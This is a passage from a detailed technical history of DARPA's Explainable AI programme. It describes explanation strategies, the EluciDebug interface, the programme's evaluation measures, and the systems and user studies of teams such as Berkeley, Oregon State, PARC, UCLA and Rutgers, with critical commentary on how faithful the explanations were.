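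Deep explanation modifies a neural network or adds another one to it. Engineers can choose the training data, the layers or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) so that the network learns features people can recognise. They can also label the parts of a network that respond to recognisable things, or train a second network to write explanations, as other networks write captions for photographs. In Gunning's example, such a system identifies a downy woodpecker and cites its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. DARPA noted that the second network might write its explanation without identifying the features the first network had used. It could cite the red spot even if the spot played no part in the classification.

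The interpretable-models strategy avoids this difficulty by learning a structure that people can read. DARPA's examples include models of causal relationships and Bayesian rule lists, which are short lists of if-then rules learned from data. The agency wanted to fund this work even if the models predicted less well.

Model induction treats a finished model as a black box. Software changes the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. With a loan model, for example, it might alter one application many times and find that, for similar applications, each extra month on the term adds about a point to the predicted risk. The method works with almost any model, but it explains the simpler model rather than the original. DARPA also suggested richer versions that would use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of what the system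 had done.

That last suggestion is close to what Wick and Thompson had proposed for expert systems, and it carries the same risk of hiding faults. DARPA put it in the same programme as rule lists that a person can follow exactly. Both count as explainable models in DARPA's terms, so a reader cannot tell from the label how faithful the explanations are.

### Reasons for separating the model from the interface

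DARPA treated the model and the interface as separate research problems but did not give a general argument for doing so. Its documents include some of the reasons, and other researchers supplied the rest.

The most obvious reason is that training a neural network and designing a display that people can use require different skills. DARPA described machine learning and human-computer interaction as two research communities, but used the difference as a reason to bring them together. Gunning's briefing called for each development team to include a lead researcher or group from each community. The argument for dividing the work between specialists came from Barzilay and colleagues in 1998.

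DARPA argued for reusable interfaces, because developers can attach an interface to many models if it accepts a common type of raw explanation. The agency encouraged teams to build interfaces that worked with many machine learning techniques, including existing ones. It also wanted a plug-and-play architecture, in which a developer could replace one component without rebuilding the others.

A separate translator can also adapt the same raw explanation to different users, as Swartout's did when it hid housekeeping steps from doctors. DARPA did not give this reason in 2016. It told bidders that explanations did not need to be tailored to the user's expertise, and that the evaluator would select test participants with average expertise in the field. Matt Turek, who was managing the programme in July 2021, did make the argument in his slides from that month, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He distinguishes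 developers, who want fine detail so that they can modify a system, from end users, who need help with decisions. Policymakers and regulators are another group, who need to know whether a system's decisions are defensible and comply with the rules.

The remaining reason is measurement. DARPA planned to measure the model's accuracy separately from the effectiveness of its explanations, which would show whether better explanations came with lower accuracy. These measurements do not separate the two stages of the explanation itself, so if users perform badly, they do not show whether the raw explanation is wrong or the display is confusing. Finding out requires an experiment like the one with school mathematics problems, which varied only the format. Others, including Jacovi and Goldberg, also argued for measuring faithfulness separately from users' reactions.

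DARPA separated the model from the interface only conceptually. Its announcement required every development team to propose both and develop them jointly as one integrated system, because DARPA thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from the right combination of the two fields. A team could therefore change its model to suit its interface. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, the language model has to work with whatever attributions SHAP produces.

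### EluciDebug, the precedent for the interface

DARPA's example of an explanation interface was EluciDebug, a small program that looks like an email reader. It sorts messages into folders, explains each choice, and lets the user correct the explanation (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*).

They began with principles. An explanation should be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true of the model, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. It should also not overwhelm the reader. Users should be able to act on the explanation directly, undo their actions, see that the program takes their corrections into account, and see the effect of even small changes.

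EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. With two folders, hockey and baseball, its calculation for a message $d$ can be written as

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{hockey}\mid d)}{\Pr(\text{baseball}\mid d)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{hockey})}{\Pr(\text{baseball})} \times \prod_n \left(\frac{\Pr(w_n\mid \text{hockey})}{\Pr(w_n\mid \text{baseball})}\right)^{f_n}$$

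where $w_n$ is a word the classifier knows and $f_n$ is the number of times it occurs in the message. The first fraction on the right compares the sizes of the folders. Suppose the hockey folder has six messages and the baseball folder four, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The new message contains "stanley", which is four times as common in hockey messages, and "tiger", which is twice as common in baseball messages. The odds are then 1.5 × 4 × ½ = 3 to 1 in favour of hockey, a probability of 75%.

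The interface shows the words as a cloud. Each word's size depends on its ratio and its colour on the folder it supports, so "stanley" appears larger than "tiger" and in a different colour. Below the cloud, a bar chart shows the sizes of the folders, and a final panel combines the two kinds of evidence into a level of confidence. The screen shows every factor in the formula, whereas the top-three rule for the loan letter dropped half the features.

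The interface also restricted the choice of model. The classifier had to respond to corrections immediately and be simple enough to explain soundly and completely without overwhelming users. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes for these reasons. They started it with ten words, after finding that increasing the number to 50 did not improve its accuracy. They note that explaining a neural network as a decision tree would make the explanation less sound, because it would describe a different model, and that showing only the top ten of 10,000 features would make the explanation less complete. Model induction likewise describes a different model, and most SHAP narratives include only the top features.

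To test the program, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could improve only by sorting messages. Afterwards, everyone took a written test of their mental models, in which they predicted where a classifier would put 12 short messages and explained why.

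The group with explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52% more than the other group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the averages were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. Participants did much worse on questions about folder sizes, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Most people in both groups got none of these questions right, even though the full program had shown the folder sizes accurately in its explanation of every message.

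The 52% probably overstates what people had learned. During the test, the group with explanations could see a list of important words similar to the one in the program, and the other group could not. Some of the first group's advantage may have come from reading the list.

The results for accuracy were also mixed. The group with explanations produced better classifiers, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85, against 0.77 for the group without. But when the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. That group had sorted an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the group with explanations. The full program also gave its users new ways to correct the classifier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the correction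 tools.

DARPA described EluciDebug's interface as basic because its model was so simple, and asked bidders to explain more complex systems, which is much harder. EluciDebug's explanations could be sound, complete and short at the same time because its classifier multiplies a few ratios together. A deep network has millions of parameters, so any explanation short enough to read has to simplify the network or leave most of it out.

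### Teams, problems and phases

DARPA funded 11 development teams, each of which built both a model and an interface. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the developers, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. Gunning had expected each development team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The systems ranged from a causal model whose explanations were written narratives to a method that explained a classifier by selecting examples from its training data.

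The teams worked in two areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, a system classifies events in large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which to pursue or report. In autonomy, a system learns to control a simulated vehicle or other agent, and an operator decides how to use it in future. DARPA chose these areas because they match two main types of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and two military needs. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both.

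Phase 1 began in May 2017 and lasted 18 months, during which each team tested its system on a problem it chose. For Phase 2, which was to last 30 months, DARPA planned to test all the teams in an area on the same problems. By November 2017 Gunning had a list of candidate problems that included answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games such as StarCraft II, and controlling vehicles.

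The psychology team had to summarise existing theories of explanation and then turn them into a computational model, which DARPA wanted to use to predict how well an explanation would work. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues published the summary in February 2019 as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long review of what makes a good explanation of an AI system. It covers earlier programs that explained or taught, and its authors include William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN.

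### How the programme measured explanations

The psychology team also described how an explanation should affect a user. The user receives the explanation and revises their mental model, and a better mental model improves their performance. With experience, their initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust, meaning they know when to rely on the system and when not to. The evaluator based its measures on this sequence. The last column of the table gives invented examples for a system that flags videos for an analyst.

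| Measure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Accuracy compared with leading systems that give no explanations | How many flagged videos really show a truck being loaded |
| Explanation goodness | Features of the explanation, judged against set criteria | A reviewer scores the explanation against a checklist |
| Satisfaction | The user's rating of the explanation's completeness, usefulness and accuracy | The analyst rates the explanation from 1 to 7 |
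| Mental model | The user's understanding of the system and ability to predict its behaviour | The analyst predicts which new videos the system will flag |
| Task performance | The user's success at the job the system supports | The analyst finds more relevant videos in an hour |
| Appropriate trust | The user's ability to tell when to rely on the system | The analyst accepts correct flags and rejects false alarms |
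| Correctability | The user's ability to find and correct errors | The analyst stops the system from using shadows as evidence |

DARPA treated correctability as extra credit. None of these measures, including the user's rating of accuracy, requires anyone to compare an explanation with what the model computed. The mental-model test comes closest to checking faithfulness, because a user who has learned from a false explanation will often predict the system's behaviour wrongly. But a false explanation can still pass if it leads the user to the right predictions.

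Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments. Participants might use the new system with full, partial or no explanations, or a leading conventional system that cannot explain its output. Suppose analysts catch 70% of false alarms with full explanations, 60% with the same system and no explanations, and 65% with the conventional system. The explanations add 10 points, but the new model without them is 5 points worse than the conventional one, so the net gain is 5 points. An experiment that compared only full explanations with the conventional system would show the net gain but not the two effects that produced it. The partial condition tests which parts of an explanation make a difference, for example by removing the text and leaving the heat map.

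DARPA also planned evaluations at three levels of cost. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked, test explanations perhaps monthly on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), and run more intensive studies once a year. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had concluded that automated checks would not be enough and that researchers have to judge an explanation by how it helps people.

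### What changed between the plan and the outcome

Gunning, Turek and two colleagues reviewed the programme in a 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*. By then, DARPA had changed the plan in several ways.

The biggest change was to drop the common test problems. In 2019, Gunning and Aha already described the Phase 2 problems as ones that the developers and the evaluator would select together. Without common problems, the teams could cover a wider range of tasks, but their results became hard to compare. If one team's explanations help people identify birds and another team's help people judge a game-playing agent, nobody can tell from the two results which design is better. The programme could therefore show that particular explanations worked in particular settings, but it could not rank the three modelling strategies.

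According to the retrospective, the computational model of explanation proved unachievable. Gunning and Aha had already replaced "computational" with "theoretical" in the schedule they published in 2019. The psychology team gave a more positive account. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) reports a mathematical model with two levels of learning: gradually adjusting a mental model through feedback, and deliberately constructing and testing hypotheses.

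The two accounts are compatible, because DARPA wanted both a model of how users learn and predictions of how well the development teams' explanations would work. It planned to check those predictions against the evaluation results every year, but Mueller's summary doesn't mention any such check. Without reliable predictions, developers still have to run a study to find out whether a new explanation helps people.

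The evaluator added a scoring system for user studies, which the original plan had not included. It assessed how well a team had designed its study, so a high score did not mean that the explanation had worked. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, developed a separate scorecard for the AI systems, covering the ways a system helps users explain its behaviour to themselves.

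About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. According to Turek, research teams guided 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 (85%) worked through the studies by themselves, for example on Mechanical Turk. DARPA had designed the programme for intelligence analysts and test operators, and results from online volunteers or paid workers may not apply to those users, although some of the 10,800 may have been specialists.

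Turek draws several general lessons from the studies:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need the help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
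- Measurements of the same thing can change over time.

People's preference for explanations reflects satisfaction and does not show that they made better decisions. The lesson about errors matters more for practical use, since a user gains little from checking a system that is right. Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons, which combine studies with different tasks and kinds of explanation. The lessons about difficulty and mental effort conflict for a designer, because a user with a hard task has less attention for reading an explanation.

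### Evidence on the trade-off

The programme produced some evidence against its own assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. The retrospective reports that work on explainability can improve a model's performance, and Turek gives the example of Guided Zoom, a technique from the team at the University of California, Berkeley. Guided Zoom uses an algorithm originally developed for explanation to find the parts of a picture that led a neural network to its first prediction. It compares these parts with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can then correct the prediction. The technique is most useful for telling apart very similar things, such as variants of the same aircraft.

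Guided Zoom raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. On the birds, this removed about 15% of the errors. These results show that an explanation tool can also make a model more accurate. They do not test the relationship in DARPA's graph, which compares types of model. The classifier in Guided Zoom is still a neural network and may be no easier to understand than before. Turek's 2021 slides still include the graph, with the same label, "notional".

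### The XAI Toolkit

DARPA had asked the teams to deliver software that later developers could combine into new systems. This led to the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) from Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley team. Kitware set out to collect the programme's research results in one public repository and to find organisations that wanted to use them.

*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes a package in the toolkit that produces heat maps without access to a model's internals. One component makes many altered copies of a picture, for example by sliding a patch across it, and the model processes each copy. Another component turns the changes in the model's output into a map. If the model becomes much less confident that it has found a pedestrian whenever the patch covers the feet, the feet get a high score. A separate web tool then draws the map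 over the picture and lets the user adjust how the map looks. Hu and colleagues split the process into steps so that developers can reuse and recombine the components, one of DARPA's original reasons for wanting modular software.

In one test, Hu and colleagues used the package to compare two models that detect people and vehicles in drone pictures. The models made similar detections with high confidence, but the heat maps suggested that one relied on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other on their torsos. A tester could use such a difference to guess which model is more likely to fail when people are partly hidden. Hu and colleagues warn that heat maps can mislead and do not always reflect the model faithfully.

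The package is mainly for data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners, whereas the users DARPA had in mind in 2016 were experts in their own fields and not in AI. Like the old rule traces, the toolkit has served engineers more than end users. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the toolkit's move from the DARPA programme into a Defense Department programme for testing AI. In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million contract for work on XAITK and a companion toolkit that tests how well computer vision models cope with altered images. XAITK's current documentation prioritises methods that treat the model as a black box, because the people who test a model may not have access to its internals.

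## What the DARPA teams built and tested

The 11 development teams used very different methods to explain their models to users. Some trained a second neural network to write sentences. Others labeled parts of the first network, charted its estimates or picked examples from its training data. The second stages also differed in how much information they received from the model, from little more than its final answer to every number that determined it.

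### Berkeley: a second network that writes reasons

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished reflexive explanations from rational ones. According to Gunning and Aha, a system gives reflexive explanations without any model of the user, and selects rational ones by reasoning about what the user believes. When a self-driving car slows down for a pedestrian on a wet road, a reflexive explainer might mention the pedestrian every time. A rational one might mention the wet road instead if the passenger has often seen the car stop for people. The Berkeley explainers described here are all reflexive.

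*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) described the first of them a few months before DARPA's call for proposals. One neural network identifies which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belongs to, with 84% accuracy. It passes a second network the species name and 8,192 numbers from its second-to-last layer, which summarise the photograph. The second network writes a sentence word by word.

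The second network learned from sentences that people had written about the same photographs. Nobody had asked these people to explain a classification, and a description such as "a white bird with grey wings" fits several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore also rewarded the network for sentences that allowed a third network, which saw only the text, to identify the species. Training minimises

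$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\bigl[p(C\mid \tilde{w})\bigr]$$

where $L_R$ measures how badly the network predicts the words people used, $\tilde{w}$ is a sentence it writes for image $I$ and species $C$, and $p(C\mid\tilde{w})$ is the probability that the third network gives to the correct species. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. For a bronzed cowbird, the resulting network mentions the red eye, a fairly rare feature, while a version without the reward or the species name calls the bird nearly all black.

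The training formula does not take into account how the first network reached its answer, so training does not solve the problem that DARPA noted with second networks. A sentence scores well if it resembles what people write and identifies the species. Hendricks and colleagues call such sentences justifications, and distinguish them from introspective explanations, which might mention the high activation of a particular filter. They chose justifications because people who know little about computer vision may find them more useful. Wick and Thompson had defended reconstructed explanations of expert systems on similar grounds.

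Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best and random ranking would average 3. According to the paper's results table, the second-best average (2.92) belonged to a version that never received the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. The experts therefore only slightly preferred sentences about the bird in the photograph to generic descriptions of its species.

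The species name could also override the photograph. When the researchers gave the second network pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, both labelled as painted buntings, it wrote sentences that mentioned colours the birds did not have.

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check for this problem. The system first writes 100 candidate sentences and splits them into phrases such as "red beak". Another network finds the best match for each phrase in the photograph and draws a box around it. A component called the phrase critic then scores the matches, and the system shows the user the fluent sentence with the highest score. The critic learned from pairs of correct and altered sentences, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak".

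Mechanical Turk workers judged the explanations for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62.0% of sentences with the critic and 52.1% without it. The paper's table gives these figures, but its text gives 59.7% and 51.5%. Even with the critic, more than a third of the explanations contained something the judges did not find in the photograph. One explanation described a red beak on a bird that had a black beak and was holding a red fruit. The critic also compares the sentence only with the photograph, not with what the classifier used to make its decision.

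### Explanations that help people spot errors

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, trained a second network on reasons instead of descriptions. They collected about 96,000 reasons, written by people to justify either an answer to a question about a photograph or a judgment of what activity it showed. When a user asks whether a meal is healthy, the system might answer no, highlight a hot dog in the photograph and write a sentence that mentions the hot dog and its toppings.

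To test whether the explanations were useful, Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the question and the correct answer, but not the system's own answer. Half of the system's answers were wrong. For questions, people guessed correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. For activities, the figure rose from 51.5% to 80.5%. Park and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

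Participants could have made these large gains without learning how the system works. The second network receives the system's answer and writes a reason for it. If the system wrongly decides that someone is vacuuming, the explanation describes vacuuming, and anyone who knows the correct activity can see that the system is wrong. Showing participants the system's answer alone would have exposed the error just as well.

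The highlighting has a related weakness, because the second network produces its own heat map, separate from the one the first network uses to find the answer. Park and colleagues compared both maps with the areas that people marked as evidence, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The second network's maps scored 0.34 for questions and 0.39 for activities, while the first network's scored 0.22 and 0.01. The user therefore sees the map that better matches human judgment but is probably less faithful to how the first network found the answer.

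### Text that feeds the decision

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to connect the two networks more closely in a driving system. They aligned the attention of the network that writes explanations with that of the network that controls the car, so that both focus on similar parts of the video. For example, the system might explain that the car is driving forward because no other cars are in its lane. Alignment makes the text less likely to mention something the controller ignored, but the two networks can still use the same part of the video differently.

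Two years later, *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) described a system that generates text before it makes a driving decision. It generates an observation, for example that the road is wet, and turns it into a command, such as "slow down". The controller receives the command along with the video, so the text influences the driving, but it may leave out other factors that also do.

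This arrangement also lets people advise the car. In a simulator, the car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed less often when the researchers supplied the observation "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

Twenty people then rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Heat maps and written explanations raised their trust slightly, and seeing the car accept advice raised it significantly. But those who saw the car accept advice also saw it drive better, so it is unclear how much each raised their trust. Participants also rated how much the car had improved, but they did not have to predict when it would fail, which would have tested whether their trust was appropriate.

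### Oregon State: named features and reward bars

Oregon State University worked on agents that learn by trial and reward to make a series of decisions. After training the network that makes a decision, the software trains an explanation network that reduces the decision to a few features. These features have no names at first. According to Gunning and Aha, an expert in the field describes each one, and the interface uses the descriptions in its explanations. The programmer can also name some things in advance, such as the types of reward the agent receives.

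An expert who labels a feature after training is interpreting what the network has learned, and may be wrong. A reward type is less likely to be misinterpreted because its meaning is fixed before training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations built on reward types, so its results do not show how well the experts' labels work.

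They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four quadrants on every turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses them for damage to itself and its friends. For each possible action, the agent estimates its future score from six types of reward and adds the estimates together:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ is the action and $c$ is a type of reward. Suppose the agent predicts that attacking a large fort will bring 120 points from destroying enemy forts and −30 from damage to friendly ones. For attacking a small fort, it predicts 60 and −5. The totals are 90 and 55, so it attacks the large fort.

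The interface draws each estimate as a bar. Like SHAP values, the bars add up to the model's output, but the agent itself adds these numbers to produce that output, so they don't have to be approximated afterwards. The interface can also show heat maps, usually called saliency maps in this field. To make one, the software alters an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30%, and measures how much each estimate changes.

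The experiment had 124 participants, none of whom was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI. One group saw only the game and the agent's actions. The others also saw the bars, the saliency maps or both. On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's attack before seeing its choice or any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

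The group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

No group's predictions improved over the session. On three of the turns, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. Some of those with both explanations tried to use everything on the screen, while people without explanations applied a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Every bar was accurate, but Kulesza and colleagues' warning about overwhelming the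 reader still applies.

On another turn, the agent's choice depended on how much weight it gave its own health. No participant who saw only the bars predicted the choice correctly. Anderson and colleagues think those participants needed the saliency maps, which could show that weight.

The bars did reveal a fault in the agent, which expected to lose points for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random in order to explore, and its estimates still included those losses after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars. The fault was hard to see from behaviour, because the agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other choice.

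Other researchers in the programme were more doubtful about saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen were at the University of Massachusetts, a partner in the Charles River Analytics team. Their paper, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), found that people often used the maps to support subjective, unfalsifiable claims about game-playing agents. So they turned such claims about agents playing Atari games into hypotheses and tested them by reasoning about what the agent would do if the game were different. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use the maps mainly for exploration, typically by inspecting a few decisions of one agent.

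### PARC: a cognitive layer for drones

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) put an extra layer between the model and the explanation. Its system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), explains what simulated drones do. Gunning and Aha describe a learning layer of neural networks, a cognitive layer that connects the networks' patterns to symbols people can use, and an explanation layer that the user sees. The cognitive layer uses ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought. PARC wanted the system and its users to agree on terms and their meanings, which is the "common ground" in the name.

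The cognitive layer does a similar job to the simplified second model that Barzilay and colleagues added to an expert system. It is harder to build for neural networks because nobody wrote the patterns that its symbols stand for.

Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) report the project's results in *Explaining autonomous drones*. The drones carried supplies to units in the mountains, and users had to decide which of two drones was better for each mission. A "What" explanation compared the drones' actions in words. A "Why" explanation gave reasons based on each drone's strengths, which the researchers had identified through experiments with counterfactuals (altered situations). A "Where" explanation marked the risks on a map.

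One branch of the project tested whether these explanations taught people to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants saw an explanation only after choosing, and the explanations had a small effect. People did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

The test was demanding because a mission combines terrain, flight decisions and goals, so what a user learns about one ridge may be of little use at the next. Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations for such problems would help more if users received them before deciding. That seems sensible, since users could then apply the explanation directly to the current mission, but the conclusion came from reflecting on the project, and the experiment did not test it. Giving explanations before decisions would also change what counts as success, because a user can make a good decision with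 an explanation and still be unable to predict the drone's behavior without one.

### UCLA: choosing what to show in a dialogue

In the system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the first stage produces a parse graph, which already has a readable structure. It divides a scene into parts much as a grammar diagram divides a sentence. A graph of a running person might split the body into upper and lower parts, split the upper part into arms and a torso, and record the pose of each part.

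*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways the system can find a body part. It can detect an arm directly from the image, infer an upper body from the arms and torso it has already found, or infer a leg from the outline of the lower body. An explanation can draw on any of these steps, but the neural networks that supply the underlying image features are still opaque.

The name X-ToM refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what somebody else believes. The system keeps one graph of what it has found in the image and another of what it estimates the user has understood. In a training game, the user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running. If the user asks where the left arm is, the system sharpens a circular area around the arm, then updates its estimate of what the user knows. It learns by trial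 and reward where to place each circle and how large and sharp to make it. This approach is close to the rational explanation that the Berkeley team proposed.

A user can win this game just by seeing more of the photograph, without learning anything about the system. Akula and colleagues therefore added a second phase, in which users see new, sharp photographs and predict what the system will detect.

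They calculate justified trust from these predictions. Justified positive trust is the percentage of the system's successes that the user expected, and justified negative trust is the percentage of its failures that the user expected. Suppose the system is right on 80 photographs and wrong on 20. A user who expected 60 of the successes and 5 of the failures scores 75% for positive trust and 25% for negative trust. A user who trusts the system blindly never expects a failure and scores 100% and 0%, so researchers can identify blind trust by looking at both scores.

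Akula and colleagues report that X-ToM significantly outperformed existing methods on trust, reliance and satisfaction, and that saliency maps did not effectively improve trust. Unlike a saliency map, X-ToM names parts of the scene, answers questions and adapts to the user, so a comparison with saliency maps alone cannot show which of these features helped.

The team later applied the idea to an ordinary image classifier, which has no parse graph. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a raw explanation called a fault-line, the smallest set of recognisable features that someone would have to add to or remove from an image to change its label. To turn a goat into a sheep, for instance, the system would add wool and remove the beard and horns. The translation is that the classifier chose "goat" mainly because the animal has a beard and horns and no wool. To stay short, the explanation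 leaves out other features that may also have influenced the classifier.

A classifier with thousands of labels has too many pairs of labels to compare them all, so the system uses its estimate of the user's understanding to choose a pair. If the user doubts that the classifier can recognise people at all, the system explains why a photograph shows a woman and not a deer. If the user doubts only that it can tell women from men, the system compares those two. Akula and colleagues report higher trust and satisfaction than with feature attributions or pixel-based counterfactuals.

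### Rutgers: teaching by example

Rutgers University's explainer writes no sentences. It shows the user a few examples from the data, chosen so that a person who sees them will draw the right conclusion about the model. The method, Bayesian teaching, needs a mathematical model of how people learn. Its standard form is

$$P(D\mid\theta)=\frac{P_L(\theta\mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'}P_L(\theta\mid D')\,P(D')}$$

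where $\theta$ is the conclusion the learner should reach, $D$ is a possible set of examples, and $P_L(\theta\mid D)$ is the probability that the learner reaches the conclusion after seeing that set. $P(D)$ expresses any prior preference between sets, such as a preference for short ones. The explainer favours sets with a high $P(D\mid\theta)$.

A classifier meant to tell gulls from crows might instead go by whether the sea is in the picture. The learner thinks the classifier is equally likely to use the bird or the background, and expects it to follow whichever rule it uses nine times out of ten. One possible set of examples shows a gull by the sea labelled "gull" and a crow in a field labelled "crow". Both rules predict these labels, so the learner still gives each rule a 50% chance.

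Another set shows a crow on a beach labelled "gull" and a gull in a field labelled "crow". If the classifier uses the background, the probability of both labels is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it uses the bird, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The learner's belief that the classifier uses the background rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. With only these two sets and no prior preference between them, the formula gives the second set a probability of 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50), or 66%. Software that always picks the more probable set would therefore show the learner the two mistakes.

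The explainer needs the data and the model's conclusions, but it doesn't need names for anything inside the model. But it depends heavily on its assumptions about the learner. For example, a user who doesn't notice backgrounds might just decide that the classifier is bad at birds.

Gunning and Aha report that in experiments with unfamiliar images, the examples made people's reasoning about a model more accurate. With familiar kinds of images, the examples helped people judge when to trust the model's predictions. In a separate test, a short guided explanation of a large collection of texts helped people summarise the collection accurately. Gunning and Aha give no sample sizes or scores for these results, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

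### Other translation designs

Raytheon BBN Technologies attached labels to individual neurons, an approach that researchers later extended to language models. If neurons labelled "wheels" and "handlebars" are active when the network recognises a bicycle, the system can write that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Berkeley's bird explainer might produce a very similar sentence, but Raytheon BBN's wording depends on what happened inside the network. The interface also shows heat maps and similar training cases, and explains why the system rejected other answers.

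Charles River Analytics looked for user-defined concepts in the model's internal representation. The software then included or removed each concept and recorded the effect on the output. It built a causal model from the results and wrote a narrative explaining the main causes to the user. The team demonstrated the method on a pedestrian detector and the Atari game Amidar.

The remaining four teams used other raw material:

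- Carnegie Mellon University traced an agent's choices back to the training data that had influenced them most.
- SRI International combined written justifications with highlighted visual evidence. Gunning and Aha say that its early studies found a substantial improvement in users' performance, but give no figures.
- The University of Texas at Dallas used probabilistic models that users could inspect and correct.
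- Texas A&M University trained simpler models to imitate deep networks and took its explanations from the simpler ones.

### How much each second stage could see

The table compares the systems that had user studies. The middle column lists what the second stage received from the first, along with any information about the user.

| System | What the second stage received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, birds (2016) | Image features and the predicted species | Average rank of 2.78 from two experts, against 2.92 for sentences written without the photograph |
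| Berkeley, questions and activities (2018) | The image, the question (if any) and the predicted answer | People judged whether the system was right 12.5 and 29 points more accurately |
| Berkeley, driving with advice (2020) | Attended parts of the video; the text then fed the controller | Explanations raised trust slightly, and advice raised it more |
| Oregon State | All six estimates behind each action, and their sensitivity to changes | Better descriptions of the agent, but no improvement in predictions over time |
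| PARC | Symbols from the cognitive layer and results of experiments on the drones | Small effect on choosing the better drone |
| UCLA, X-ToM | The parse graph and an estimate of the user's understanding | More justified trust than with existing methods |
| Rutgers | The data, the model's conclusions and a model of the learner | More accurate reasoning about the model |

Explanations that drew on more of the model did not reliably produce better results. Park and colleagues recorded the largest gain in the table with an explainer that worked mainly from the image and the answer. The reward bars showed everything that determined the agent's action, but people who saw them did not get better at predicting it. However, the tasks were very different. Recognising a wrong answer is fairly easy for someone who has the right one, while predicting an agent's next move is harder.

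A fair test would keep the model and the task the same and change only what the second stage had access to. None of the studies in the table did this. Park and colleagues came closest to the reverse. They kept the explainer's access to the model the same and changed the sentences it learned from. Participants judged the system correctly on 80.5% of activities when the explainer had learned from people's reasons, compared with 72.5% when it had learned from plain descriptions.

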